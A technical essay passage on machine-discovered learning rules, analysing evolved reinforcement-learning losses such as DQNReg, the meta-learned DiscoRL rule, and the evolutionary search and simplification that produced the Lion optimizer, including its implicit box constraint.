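Taking the maximum is known to overestimate action values. If two actions are both worth 4 and the network estimates them at 3 and 5, the target uses 5, and this overestimate spreads to earlier states.

In 2018 Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss for agents, a neural network that takes the agent's history into account. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits this loss with greatly improving learning efficiency. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wanted losses that people could read and that would work in any environment. Each candidate was a computational graph of up to 20 nodes that took the state, action, reward and discount factor as inputs and output a single number, the loss. A node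 could apply a neural network or one of about two dozen operations, and each input and output had a type, so the same graph could run on any task.

The search used AutoML-Zero's evolutionary method, with a population of 300 programs, tournaments of 25 and one kind of mutation, which replaced a single node with a random operation. Each new program first had to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart, a task called CartPole, before it was tested on harder tasks. Fitness was the average score over all training episodes, which favors fast learning as well as a good final result. About 70% of the proposed programs behaved the same as earlier ones, so the search reused the earlier scores. In 72 hours on 300 processors, it evaluated around 20,000 programs, or roughly one processor-hour each.

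The search started from random graphs and arrived at exactly the DQN loss when trained on CartPole and a spacecraft-landing task. With CartPole alone, it found the same loss without the discount factor. The parts it could use already included the value network, its target copy, the discount factor and the maximum operation, so the idea of a value estimate was built in. The search still had to find, among all the ways to connect those parts, the rule that moves the estimate towards the reward plus the next estimate.

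### DQNReg and its hidden charge

Co-Reyes and colleagues also started searches from the DQN loss, which raised final training performance by 40%. One of these searches used three small grid worlds, in which the agent has to find keys, open doors or avoid moving obstacles. It produced DQNReg:

$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = 0.1\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \delta^2.$$

The extra term in DQNReg lowers the value estimate for whichever action the agent took. Co-Reyes and colleagues describe it as a regularizer that counters overestimation. They compared the estimates with true values computed from a hand-designed optimal policy. DQN often overestimated the true values, while DQNReg's estimates stayed well below them and never converged to them.

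A line of algebra, using the fact that $Y_t$ is constant during the update, makes the objective more precise:

$$\big(Q - (Y_t - 0.05)\big)^2 = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q + \text{terms that do not depend on } Q.$$

The two sides have the same gradient, so DQNReg is DQN applied to a task in which every reward is 0.05 lower. Its estimates undershoot because they include this reduction. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, the reductions add up to 5.

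The per-step penalty may also explain why DQNReg did so well on some grid worlds where other methods never obtained any reward. These tasks give a reward only on completion, so the penalty favors short routes. It also lowers the estimated values of actions the agent has already tried, which encourages exploration by making untried actions look better. But in a game with rare rewards, where the agent can end the episode by failing, the penalty could make failing early the best policy. Using DQNReg to correct value estimates therefore also changes the task.

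On four image-based Atari games that the search never used, DQNReg outscored DQN, an improved version of it called Double DQN, and PPO, a standard method explained below. On RoadRunner, it scored 65,516, against 44,127 for the best of the other three. Co-Reyes and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers and reported DQNReg's score from its best training snapshot, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

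All of the best programs in that run had the form $\delta^2 + kQ$. Mutation found the $kQ$ term, but people influenced the size of $k$ by including multiplication by one tenth in the list of operations. Another search produced DQNClipped, which combines two maximum operations and outperformed DQN on the training tasks and on several others. Co-Reyes and colleagues split this loss into four cases and measured how often each applied. For about 95% of training it behaved like the ordinary DQN loss, and in the rest, mostly early on, it lowered the Q-value estimates.

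### From a learned penalty to a written formula

Other methods adjust the policy directly. The policy assigns each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The simplest objective is $rA$, where $r$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and $A$, the advantage, is how much better than expected the action turned out. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and $A = 1$, then $rA = 1.5$. Large changes are risky because the evidence comes from the old policy, so in PPO the objective stops increasing once the ratio passes a limit, such as 1.2. The same rule can be written as $rA$ minus a penalty called the drift, which here is $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$.

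*Mirror Learning* (2022) allows any such penalty, or drift, that is never negative and whose value and slope are both zero when the policy has not changed. The resulting algorithm provably improves with every update and converges to the best possible return in the limit. The guarantee is for idealized updates, which a network trained by a few gradient steps only approximates.

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched among these drifts in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*. They represented the drift as a neural network, Learned Policy Optimisation, and built the conditions into its structure. As *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains, the network has no constant terms and every input carries a factor of $(1-r)$ or $\log r$. Both factors are zero when the policy is unchanged, so the output is too. The outer loop used evolution strategies, which try many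 random changes to the network's weights and estimate from the results which direction raises the score.

They then examined the learned drift and wrote a closed-form formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, that has its main features but needs no neural network. Although the search used only one task, they report that both the learned drift and the formula outperformed PPO on simulated robots and on games similar to Atari. They did the last step of the design by hand, deciding which features of the learned function mattered and which were accidents of training. Training the same agents with the network and with the formula would test that decision.

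The theory also determined most of the implied objective before the search began. With any drift in the search space, the agent maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for changing its policy. The search could decide only how that penalty grows for good actions and for bad ones. This limits what the search can invent, but it also rules out an unexpected change like the penalty in DQNReg, which makes the agent pursue a different reward.

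### A network that sets the targets

All of these searches were built around a human concept, such as the value function in DQNReg or the drift in the 2022 work. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues tried to do without the value function. Under their rule, Learned Policy Gradient, the agent outputs a vector with no fixed meaning, and the search determines both what the vector should predict and how the agent should learn from it. The rule, trained only on toy environments, learned its own alternative to value functions and transferred to Atari games with what they call "non-trivial performance".

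Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, scaled this idea up to complex games with a method called DiscoRL, published in *Nature*. The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, that trains separate agent networks. Their summary omits the scores and most of the technical details, so those given below come from a set of reading notes on the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

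The agent has five outputs. One is its policy, $\pi$. Two are prediction vectors without a fixed meaning, $y$ for the current observation and $z$ for each possible action. People defined the meanings of the other two, an ordinary estimate of action values and an auxiliary prediction of the policy.

After the agent has played for a while, the meta-network reads a short stretch of the experience backward from the end, so that a late reward can influence what it outputs for an earlier moment. Its inputs are the agent's outputs, the rewards and the signals that an episode has ended. For each moment it returns three targets, $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent changes its weights to move its outputs towards them:

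$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + D(\hat z, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}\big].$$

$D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ applies to the two outputs with assigned meanings. Suppose the policy gives 60% to moving left and the meta-network returns a target of 70%. The slope of $D$ with respect to the agent's raw score for left is $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$, so the update raises that score. The reason 70% is a better target, if there is one, is somewhere in the meta-network's weights, not in the loss.

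### Training the rule

The meta-network starts with random weights and so begins as a random learning rule. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues had a large population of agents learn with it at the same time, each in its own environment, and measured how well they did. They then adjusted the meta-network's weights $\eta$ along the meta-gradient:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big].$$

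The first factor measures how the agents' weights $\theta$ would have differed under a slightly different meta-network. Computing it requires backpropagation through a whole window of the agents' updates. The second factor measures how the agents' performance $J$ would change if $\theta$ changed. The outer loop uses the product to determine which adjustment to the rule would have produced better agents.

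The searches for Baikal and DQNReg made random changes and then measured the score. In this outer loop, by contrast, a calculation predicts that each change will raise performance. That meets part of the definition of goal-directed design, but the prediction covers only the score, and only for a very small step. No part of the process was designed to produce, for example, a signal that anticipates large rewards.

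Junhyuk Oh, Iurii Kemaev and colleagues trained two versions of their update rule. Disco57 learned from the 57 games of the Atari benchmark. Disco103 also learned from ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and from the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. According to the *Paper Notes*, Disco57 used 128 agents and 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 used 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The best Atari rule emerged within about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as three ordinary experiments on each game would use.

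### Scores against hand-designed rules

Disco57 reportedly reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, outperforming all earlier published rules. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, usually on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The comparison included MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model, and Disco57 also took less time to train.

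However, the search had selected the rule for how well it trained agents on these same Atari games, although the new agents started from scratch. The held-out tasks are better evidence. On ProcGen, Disco57 beat the published methods in the comparison. On NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, it would have taken third place in a 2021 competition, without the game-specific rewards or hand-made subtasks that people often add. On Crafter, a survival game, it was competitive.

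Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban. Its search used ProcGen, so its scores there are not held-out results, but neither search used Crafter, NetHack or Sokoban. The comparison between the two versions supports the conclusion of Oh, Kemaev and colleagues that discovery improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, although Disco103 also had about twice the computing budget.

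Nobody ran meta-gradients and formula evolution on the same budget, so the results do not show that meta-gradients are a better way to search. Goldie and colleagues complained in 2025 of a "severe lack of comparison" between such methods. People still supplied the agent's architecture, the form of the loss and the extra outputs. The strongest results are on games with a fixed set of actions, not on robots.

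### What the predictions track

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues found that the prediction vectors $y$ and $z$ carried information about events some way ahead, especially large rewards and the future entropy of the policy, which measures how random the agent's actions will be. According to the *Paper Notes*, the predictions often spiked before such events and depended on different parts of the image than the policy and the value estimate did.

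The analysis also showed that perturbing the predictions for later moments strongly changed the targets for the current one. The rule therefore learns from its own later predictions, as temporal-difference learning does, although nobody had programmed it to do this with $y$ and $z$. This evidence comes from a change in behavior after an intervention, so it shows that the dependence exists but not what form it takes, whereas Co-Reyes and colleagues could recognize their rediscovered method by reading its formula.

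Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, notes that this analysis concerned Disco57, whereas the released rule is Disco103. Luo tested the released rule's persistent memory, a recurrent state that carries over from one update to the next throughout training. On Catch, a small game with a falling ball, agents learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule cope with small rewards. Because of the memory, the same experience can also produce different targets at different times, so the rule has no fixed loss to write down and plot.

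Luo's comparisons of Disco103 with older methods gave mixed results. Disco103 scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 on a continuing version of Catch, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 on a tracking task. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but DQN came out slightly ahead once Luo gave it a store of past experience the same size as Disco103's. These tasks are tiny and the *Nature* article used large agents, so the results are weak evidence about the article's scores. They do show that a newly discovered rule can get credit for a difference caused by the rest of the setup.

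### Who could read the objectives

Researchers did all the work of interpreting these discovered functions and rules. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen could plot Baikal, and its derivative gives the exact output at which it is lowest. Co-Reyes and colleagues saw that DQNReg lowers the value estimates, and simple algebra shows that this amounts to a penalty per step. For Lu, Kuba and colleagues, the mathematics of drifts determined the general objective in advance, and they worked out the rest from the learned function. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues could establish that DiscoRL was selected to raise game scores and that its predictions anticipate certain events. No one has derived a quantity that its updates minimize over the course of training, and there may not be one because the targets keep changing.

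The machines' share of the design does not follow the same order. The search that found Baikal built the whole formula from a short list of symbols, while the search that found DQNReg added one term to a human-written formula. The DiscoRL search set the contents of an entire network, including what the agent should predict, but people had fixed the form of the loss. In every case people also chose the score and the tasks.

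Disco103 has no readable objective, so the only way to learn how it behaves outside the settings of its search is to run it there. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested it on agents that have to cooperate, although the rule had learned from agents that train alone. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07. When they paired the agent trained by Disco103 with its partner's original, untrained version, its score fell by 0.12, so the partner's learning accounted for the apparent improvement. In Overcooked, a game in which players share a cramped kitchen, a multi-agent version of PPO did better with the partner it had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103 scored 9.96 and the PPO version 2.99, partly because the PPO agents kept getting in their new partners' way.

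## How the Lion optimizer was found, 2023

Chen Liang, Esteban Real and Quoc Le worked on both AutoML-Zero and the search that led to Lion. The Lion search looked only for an optimizer, and aimed to find one that would improve the largest models of the day. It could rewrite a single function, and ordinary software handled everything else.

### What a candidate could contain

The training loop runs this function, `train`, once per step. The function receives the weights, the gradient, the current value of the learning-rate schedule (which raises and lowers the learning rate during training) and two stored variables that start at zero. It returns an update, which the loop subtracts from the weights, and new values for the two variables. AdamW fits this form, storing its running averages $m$ and $v$ in the two variables. Candidates have no other storage, so none needs more memory between steps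 than AdamW.

A candidate can store anything in its two variables, whereas the formulas of Bello and colleagues had to use predefined running averages. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) points out that both searches fixed the outer form of the update. In the Lion search, this excludes few rules, because the function can read the weights and any new weight can be written as the old weight minus something. But it makes rules that add a small correction much easier to reach than others.

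The body of the function is a list of assignment statements and can be any length. Each statement applies one function to constants or variables and stores the result. Chen and colleagues give the number of available functions as 45 in their main text but list 43 in their appendix. Most are elementary operations such as square roots, logarithms and cosines. A few, such as length and dot product, work on whole vectors, and three supply the constants $\pi$, $e$ and $10^{-8}$. One function, $\mathrm{interp}(x, y, a) = (1-a)x + ay$, lets a program update a running average in one statement. With it, AdamW takes nine statements, leaving out the tiny $\epsilon$ and the correction for running averages that start at zero. In preliminary experiments the search could also use conditions, loops and new function definitions, but these didn't improve the results, so the final version omits them.

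The number of possible programs is roughly

$$n_p = n_f^{\,l}\; n_v^{\,n_a l},$$

for $n_f$ functions, $n_v$ variables, $n_a$ arguments per statement and $l$ statements. With 43 functions, ten variables and two arguments each, there are about $2 \times 10^{36}$ programs of ten statements, before counting the choice of constants. Good ones are rare. Chen and colleagues sampled more than two million programs at random and scored them on a cheap proxy task, and the best was still well below AdamW.

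### Random changes to AdamW

The search starts with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. It follows the same cycle as AutoML-Zero, but each tournament draws two programs instead of ten. This weaker selection gives a mediocre program a fair chance of leaving descendants.

The search also takes its mutations from AutoML-Zero. They insert a statement, delete one, or change one argument, but the search omits AutoML-Zero's mutation that rewrites a whole function. New constants come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A mutation can also multiply an existing constant by $2^a$, with $a$ drawn from the same distribution, so about two thirds of these changes leave the constant between half and twice its old value.

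Each mutation alters at most one statement, but many useful changes involve several. The search can still make these changes because it keeps statements that have no effect. For example, one mutation can insert a line that squares the momentum, and the line has no effect until a later mutation makes another statement use its result. Towards the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect.

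Chen and colleagues ran several searches from AdamW in parallel because final fitness varied a lot from run to run. Fitness stopped rising after about 300,000 programs, but a new search starting from the best program so far raised it further.

### Checking programs without running them

Training a model with every mutant would have wasted most of the computing power, so before any training, software ran each program through what Chen and colleagues call abstract execution, which steps through the statements with labels in place of numbers.

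The labels can be types and shapes. The software can then immediately detect a statement that combines arrays of incompatible shapes, and it mutates the parent again until it gets a valid child. In early experiments without this filter, so many programs were invalid that the search made no progress. Some errors, such as division by zero, appear only when the program runs.

The labels can also be hashes, short codes that identify a computation. Each input and function has its own code, and each statement's code is computed from the codes of its function and arguments. If the outputs of two programs have the same code, the programs compute the same thing, so the second can reuse the first one's score. AutoML-Zero and *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* instead recognize duplicates from the numbers that a short trial run produces. Hashing the computation takes less compute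 because nothing has to run, but it misses programs that reach the same values by different algebra, such as $\mathrm{sign}(m)$ and $m/\sqrt{m^2}$.

Finally, the software can label each variable with the statements it depends on. When it runs the program, it skips the statements that no output depends on.

By the end of a run, 89% of new programs already had a stored score, which cut the computation needed for the search about tenfold. The rate was high partly because many statements in the programs had no effect, and mutating one of them usually changed nothing.

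### Cost and baselines

For images, the proxy task was to train a three-layer vision transformer on 10% of ImageNet, at 64 by 64 pixels, for 30,000 steps. For language, it was to train a two-layer transformer on 32-token sequences of text, with a vocabulary of 3,000, for 20,000 steps. Fitness was validation accuracy or perplexity.

One search run used 100 of Google's TPU V2 chips for about 72 hours, or 300 chip-days. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and trained models with 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Chen and colleagues ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program, and put the total at about 3,000 chip-days. That is equivalent to about ten runs, which suggests the second round was as large as the first.

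Goldie and colleagues call this kind of search inefficient, because a single run needed 30,000 evaluations even though it started from hand-made optimizers. They left it out of their comparison of methods for reinforcement learning, where each evaluation also has to simulate an environment. Candidate neural networks of the same shape can run side by side on one GPU, but programs with different statements are hard to run this way.

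Chen and colleagues compared evolution with two simpler methods, giving each of those four times as much computing. The first was random search. The second was evolution restricted to mutating constants, which amounts to tuning AdamW's learning rate, decay and averaging rates. Over five runs, full evolution did significantly better than both.

The tuning baseline is the more informative of the two. Any search that starts from AdamW can beat it just by tuning its constants to a small task, and a published gain of that kind would be weak evidence for the new rule. The extra gain over the tuning baseline had to come from changing the program's statements. But the comparison covers only proxy tasks, where a program can score well by exploiting something that larger tasks lack.

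### Meta-overfitting in 50 runs

The programs often overfit the proxy task used in the search. Chen and colleagues tested them on a task about 500 times larger, without feeding the results back into the search. In one run, the score on the larger task began to fall about 15% of the way through the search, and in another, about 90% of the way through.

About half of the 50 runs reached the turning point early, and a long tail of others reached it much later. Runs that turned later found better programs, as measured by their best result on the larger task. This is partly automatic, since a score that rises for longer usually peaks higher. But the pattern still means that a run's fitness curve alone is a poor guide to the value of its programs, and that in many runs most of the computing made the optimizer worse on the larger task.

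It also means that the outcome depended heavily on chance. All 50 runs used the same method, but a run could overfit at 15% or at 90%, depending on which mutations happened to come up. A team that could do only one run would have had about an even chance of getting one that overfitted early. If the 50 runs were full size, they took about 15,000 chip-days, five times the figure Chen and colleagues give for the search.

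### The funnel

To pick programs that would transfer, the researchers took those with high fitness on the proxy task and tested them on larger tasks, which used bigger models and more training steps. The first was ten times larger than the proxy. Programs that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger than the proxy.

Suppose the search produces 100 programs. Testing all of them on the largest task would take as much compute as 10,000 proxy trials. If the middle task eliminates 90 of them, the funnel takes $100 \times 10 + 10 \times 100 = 2{,}000$. However, it also eliminates any rule that loses to the baseline at ten times the proxy's size but would have overtaken it at 100 times.

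The largest tasks in the funnel are also much smaller than the real tasks. Ranganath argues that a discovered optimizer carries over to full-scale language models only if the search tasks resemble them in gradients, scale and hardware limits. A two-layer transformer that reads 32 tokens at a time bears little resemblance to such a model.

The search produced several usable rules, and the kind it found depended on the search conditions. With less data in the proxy task, it tended to find rules with stronger protection against overfitting. One of them replaces the constant $\lambda$ in weight decay with the dot product of the gradient and the weights, so the term shrinks the weights when that product is positive and enlarges them when it is negative. Shorter searches tended to produce simple variants of AdamW. One variant sums squared gradients without discounting old ones, as the older optimizer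 AdaGrad does, but caps the sum at $\pi$.

### From the raw program to Lion

The program that became Lion had 21 statements when the search found it. The software automatically removed eight that had no effect on the update or the stored variables. One of the eight applied the built-in sign function to $v$, but the next statement overwrote the result. The remaining statements produce a sign less directly.

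The table shows the rest in the tidier form that Chen and colleagues printed, with statements grouped by purpose. Here $u$ is the update, $w$ is the weight, and $lr$ is the value of the schedule.

| Evolved program | Effect | In Lion |
|---|---|---|
| $g = \mathrm{clip}(g, lr)$ | shortens the gradient if its overall length exceeds the schedule value | dropped |
| $g = \arcsin(g)$ | changes small numbers very little | dropped |
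| $m = 0.1\,g + 0.9\,v$ | mixes the new gradient with the stored average | kept |
| $s = m \cdot m,\;\; r = \sqrt{s},\;\; u = m / r$ | gives 1 or −1 | one sign function |
| $v = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m$ | updates the stored average | replaced by $0.01\,g + 0.99\,v$ |
| $d = 0.4602\,w,\;\; u = u + d$ | adds weight decay | kept, with a strength the user sets |
| $lr = 0.0002\,lr,\;\; u = u \cdot lr$ | applies the learning rate | kept, with a rate the user sets |
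| $m = \cosh(u)$, before $u$ is multiplied by $lr$ | stores a number in $m$ | dropped |

The automatic cleaning kept the hyperbolic cosine in the last row because that statement sets $m$, which the function returns. But the next call overwrites $m$ before any working statement reads it. The software analyzed only one call at a time, so a person had to notice that the value has no effect.

Chen and colleagues removed the arcsine and the clipping because they saw no drop in quality without them. The arcsine of 0.1 is 0.1002, so it barely changes the tiny gradients of a large model. It is undefined for numbers above 1, but the clipping comes first and keeps every number within that limit, provided the schedule value never exceeds 1.

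Clipping has more effect because the gradient's size affects the stored average, even though each update is 1 or −1. Without clipping, a gradient ten times longer than usual counts ten times as much in the average.

The three statements that square $m$, take the root and divide look like leftovers of AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v}$. In the evolved program, the quantity under the root is $m^2$, so the division leaves only the sign of $m$. Replacing the three statements with a sign function gives the same result except for a weight whose average is exactly zero. In that case the evolved program, as printed, would divide zero by zero, while the sign function returns 0 and leaves only the weight decay.

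Chen and colleagues named the result Lion, for EvoLved Sign Momentum:

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\big), \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t.$$

Here $m$ is the stored average, written $v$ in the evolved program. Sign-based optimizers already existed, and the closest earlier one, signSGD, also has a version with momentum. Lion is unusual in giving the current gradient a weight of 0.1 in the step and a much smaller weight in the average it carries forward.

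### The momentum constant changed on the way

That smaller weight did not come from the search. The evolved program updates its stored average in two statements, with constants $a$ and $b$:

$$m = (1-a)\,g + a\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,g + b\,m.$$

Substituting the first into the second gives

$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-ab)\,g + ab\,v,$$

which is an ordinary running average with decay rate $ab$. It effectively averages over the last $1/(1-ab)$ steps or so. In the raw program $a$ is 0.8999999761581421, which is how a computer stores 0.9 as a 32-bit number, and $b$ is about 1.10913. Their product is 0.9982. The tidied program prints $a$ as 0.899, with the remaining digits cut off, and anyone who multiplies the printed constants gets 0.997 instead.

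| Version | Decay rate | Weight of the new gradient | Steps averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw program | 0.9982 | 0.0018 | about 560 |
| Tidied program, as printed | 0.997 | 0.003 | about 330 |
| Lion, default | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Lion, language tasks | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 |

Chen and colleagues explain Lion's default decay constant of 0.99 by saying that two interpolations with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1 are equivalent to one with about 0.99. This holds for 0.9 and 1.1, but the raw program's second constant is 1.109. Rounding it to 1.1, a change of less than 1%, shortens the memory from about 560 steps to 100. Suppose the stored average is 0.2 and a gradient of −1 arrives. Both versions move the weight in the same direction, since $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.08$ is positive. The raw program then lowers its average to 0.1979, while Lion lowers it to 0.188, a drop more than five times as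 large. If such gradients continue, Lion will reverse direction sooner.

The constant is this sensitive because the second statement nearly cancels the first. The new gradient enters $v$ through $m$ with a weight of $0.1 \times 1.109$, and the second statement then subtracts 0.109 times the gradient. If $b$ were $1/0.9 \approx 1.111$, the two would cancel completely and the stored average would stay at zero. If $b$ were slightly larger than that, the average would grow without limit. The evolved value of 1.109 is within 0.2% of this threshold.

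Rounding moved the rule away from the edge and may well have improved it. Chen and colleagues say that in their experience a lower decay rate makes training more stable. For language tasks they lowered it again, to 0.98, and raised the 0.9 to 0.95. But the published results used decay rates of 0.99 and 0.98, so they don't show how a rule with the evolved decay rate would have done on large models.

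Lion's default of 0.9 comes from AdamW and was left unchanged by the search, and its default of 0.99 came from rounding, although Chen and colleagues describe the defaults as discovered through the search. The search did discover the arrangement of the two averages, by changing a variable that once held squared gradients to hold plain ones.

### Who designed Lion

Every candidate in this search was a random mutation of an earlier program, and no language model or other learned system proposed any. This makes it easy to separate the machine's share of the six design decisions from the human share.

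| Decision | People | Search software |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | inputs, memory limit, functions, outer loop | none |
| Starting point | AdamW, and the plan to restart from the best program | the program that the last round started from |
| Proposals | the kinds of mutation and their probabilities | every change to a program |
| Fitness | the proxy tasks and the measures | none |
| Choice of winner | the funnel's tasks, and a preference for simple rules that save memory | the scores |
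| Simplification and adoption | removal of clipping, arcsine and cosine; the sign function; the constant 0.99 | removal of eight idle statements |

Chen and colleagues say that, although they tried to keep the search space open, it was inspired by popular first-order optimizers (those that use only gradients) and so is biased toward similar rules. It also lacks the functions needed for advanced second-order methods, which use information about how the gradient itself changes. Because it has no matrix multiplication, the search could not have produced a rule like Muon, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Chen and colleagues also list two other limitations, the manual work of simplification and the amount of computation the search required.

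*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) lists Lion with Adam and momentum as optimizers that "emerged from human insight". That is wrong about Lion's main idea, since nobody proposed the sign step or the second averaging weight for Lion before the search produced them. The paper's own evolutionary search also arrived at updates based on the sign. Lion's use of the sign is therefore probably not a fluke of one run, although both searches may have favored it for the same reason, such as fast progress in short training runs.

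The human work on Lion was more goal-directed than the automated search. Chen and colleagues kept simplifying because they expected shorter programs to generalize better, and they chose this program partly for its low memory use. The search's fitness score did not reward low memory use. The raw program still used both of AdamW's stored variables, one of them for the useless cosine, and memory use fell only after people noticed that one variable was enough.

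## What Lion optimizes and how it has held up, 2023 to 2026

Lion blends 90% of its stored average of past gradients with 10% of the new gradient. Apart from weight decay, it moves each weight by exactly the learning rate in the direction opposite to the blend's sign, so large and small gradients produce steps of the same size. It then mixes 1% of the new gradient into the stored average.

The table shows how three weights move during the first two steps of training, leaving out weight decay. Moves are in units of the learning rate, and the first weight has the same gradients as in the earlier AdamW example.

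| Weight | Gradients | AdamW moves | Lion moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, then −0.1 | −1, then −0.51 | −1, then +1 |
| Second | 0.002, then 0.002 | −1, then −1 | −1, then −1 |
| Third | 0.2, then 0 | −1, then −0.67 | −1, then −1 |

Lion moves the first weight back up on the second step. Its stored average started at zero and is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 after one step, so the next blend is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.0055. Adam corrects for the zero start. Xiangning Chen and colleagues, the Google team behind Lion, left the correction out because they hold that it does not change the direction of the update. In this example it would, since the corrected average is 0.5 and the blend would be 0.44, which moves the weight down. The omission should matter little in practice, because the average reaches 95% of its full size within 300 steps, and in most of their runs the learning rate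 was still climbing from near zero at that point.

The third weight stops receiving a gradient, as can happen to the weights for a rare word when a batch doesn't contain it. AdamW's steps shrink to under half a percent of the learning rate by the 50th step. Lion keeps taking full-sized steps for as long as the stored average keeps its sign. Because all its steps are full-sized, Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW, usually a third to a tenth of AdamW's in the Google experiments.

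### The best step under a limit on each weight

For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of each gradient times the move of its weight. Suppose that no weight may move by more than $\eta$. The terms of the sum are independent, so the largest predicted fall comes from moving every weight the full distance against its gradient:

$$\min_{|\Delta_i|\le\eta}\ \sum_i g_i\,\Delta_i = -\eta\sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \Delta_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

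With the first gradients in the table and $\eta = 0.001$, the predicted fall in loss is 0.00070 for the sign step and 0.00058 for gradient descent scaled so that its largest move is also 0.001. If the limit applies to the length of the whole step instead of to each weight, gradient descent is the best choice, with a predicted fall of 0.00093 at the same length as the sign step. The sign step is therefore optimal only when the limit applies to each weight separately. Lion takes the sign of the blend, so its step is optimal for a smoothed estimate of the gradient.

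### A box around the weights

Weight decay changes what the rule is aiming at. Lion's update is $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta(\mathrm{sign}(c) + \lambda\theta)$, where $c$ is the blend. Regrouping the terms gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\mathrm{sign}(c)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Every coordinate of the point in brackets is either $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$, so the point is a corner of a box centred on zero. Each step takes a weighted average of the current weights and one of these corners. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 10$, the corner's coordinates are ±0.1 and its share in the average is 0.1%. A weight that starts inside the box can never leave it. A weight of 0.5 whose gradient keeps pushing it upward still falls towards 0.1, and its distance from 0.1 halves about every 690 steps.

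Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, identified the problem that this solves:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ \text{ for every weight } i.$$

Their example has two weights and the loss $(\theta_1-1.5)^2+\theta_2^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the box limits each weight to between −2 and 2. Lion reaches the true minimum at $\theta_1 = 1.5$ because the box doesn't affect weights inside it, whereas an ordinary penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ would have stopped $\theta_1$ at 1.2. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the limit shrinks to 0.67 and Lion can't go past it, so $\theta_1$ stops there with a loss of 0.69.

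Whether this matters depends on $\lambda$, which ranged from 0.005 to 10 across the Google runs. The table shows three of them.

| Run | Learning rate | $\lambda$ | Range for each weight | Gain from Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model with 87 million weights | 0.001 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 1.96 points over AdamW |
| Same model, heavily altered training images | 0.0001 | 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.65 points over AdamW |
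| Language model with 7.5 billion weights | 0.0001 | 0.01 | −100 to 100 | no difference in perplexity from Adafactor |

In the second run, a weight could move from 0 almost to the edge of the box in a few thousand of the roughly 94,000 steps, so the box can constrain the weights. It cannot in the language run, where about 100,000 steps of at most 0.0001 can move a weight by no more than about 10, and weight decay removed at most a tenth of any weight over the whole run. The implied objective for that model was therefore effectively the training loss alone. The largest gain also came in the image run with the wider box, so a tight box is unlikely to explain Lion's advantage, although the two image runs also used different data.

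*Lions and Muons* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2025) cites a proof by Xie and Li that AdamW, which predates Lion, also reaches a solution of the box problem if it converges with step sizes that never increase. AdamW's ratio settles at a magnitude of at most about 1, so the same balance between step and decay applies. In the two image runs, AdamW's best settings for $\lambda$ were 0.3 and 1, which put the walls of its box at 3.3 and 1, several times farther out than Lion's.

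The box comes from AdamW, the search's starting point, which already had a bounded step and decoupled decay. Mutation then tightened the box from ±100, at AdamW's $\lambda = 0.01$, to about ±2.2, at the evolved program's decay constant of 0.4602. The search scored programs on validation accuracy or perplexity in short runs of tiny models, and limiting the weights was not an explicit objective.

### What noise does inside the box

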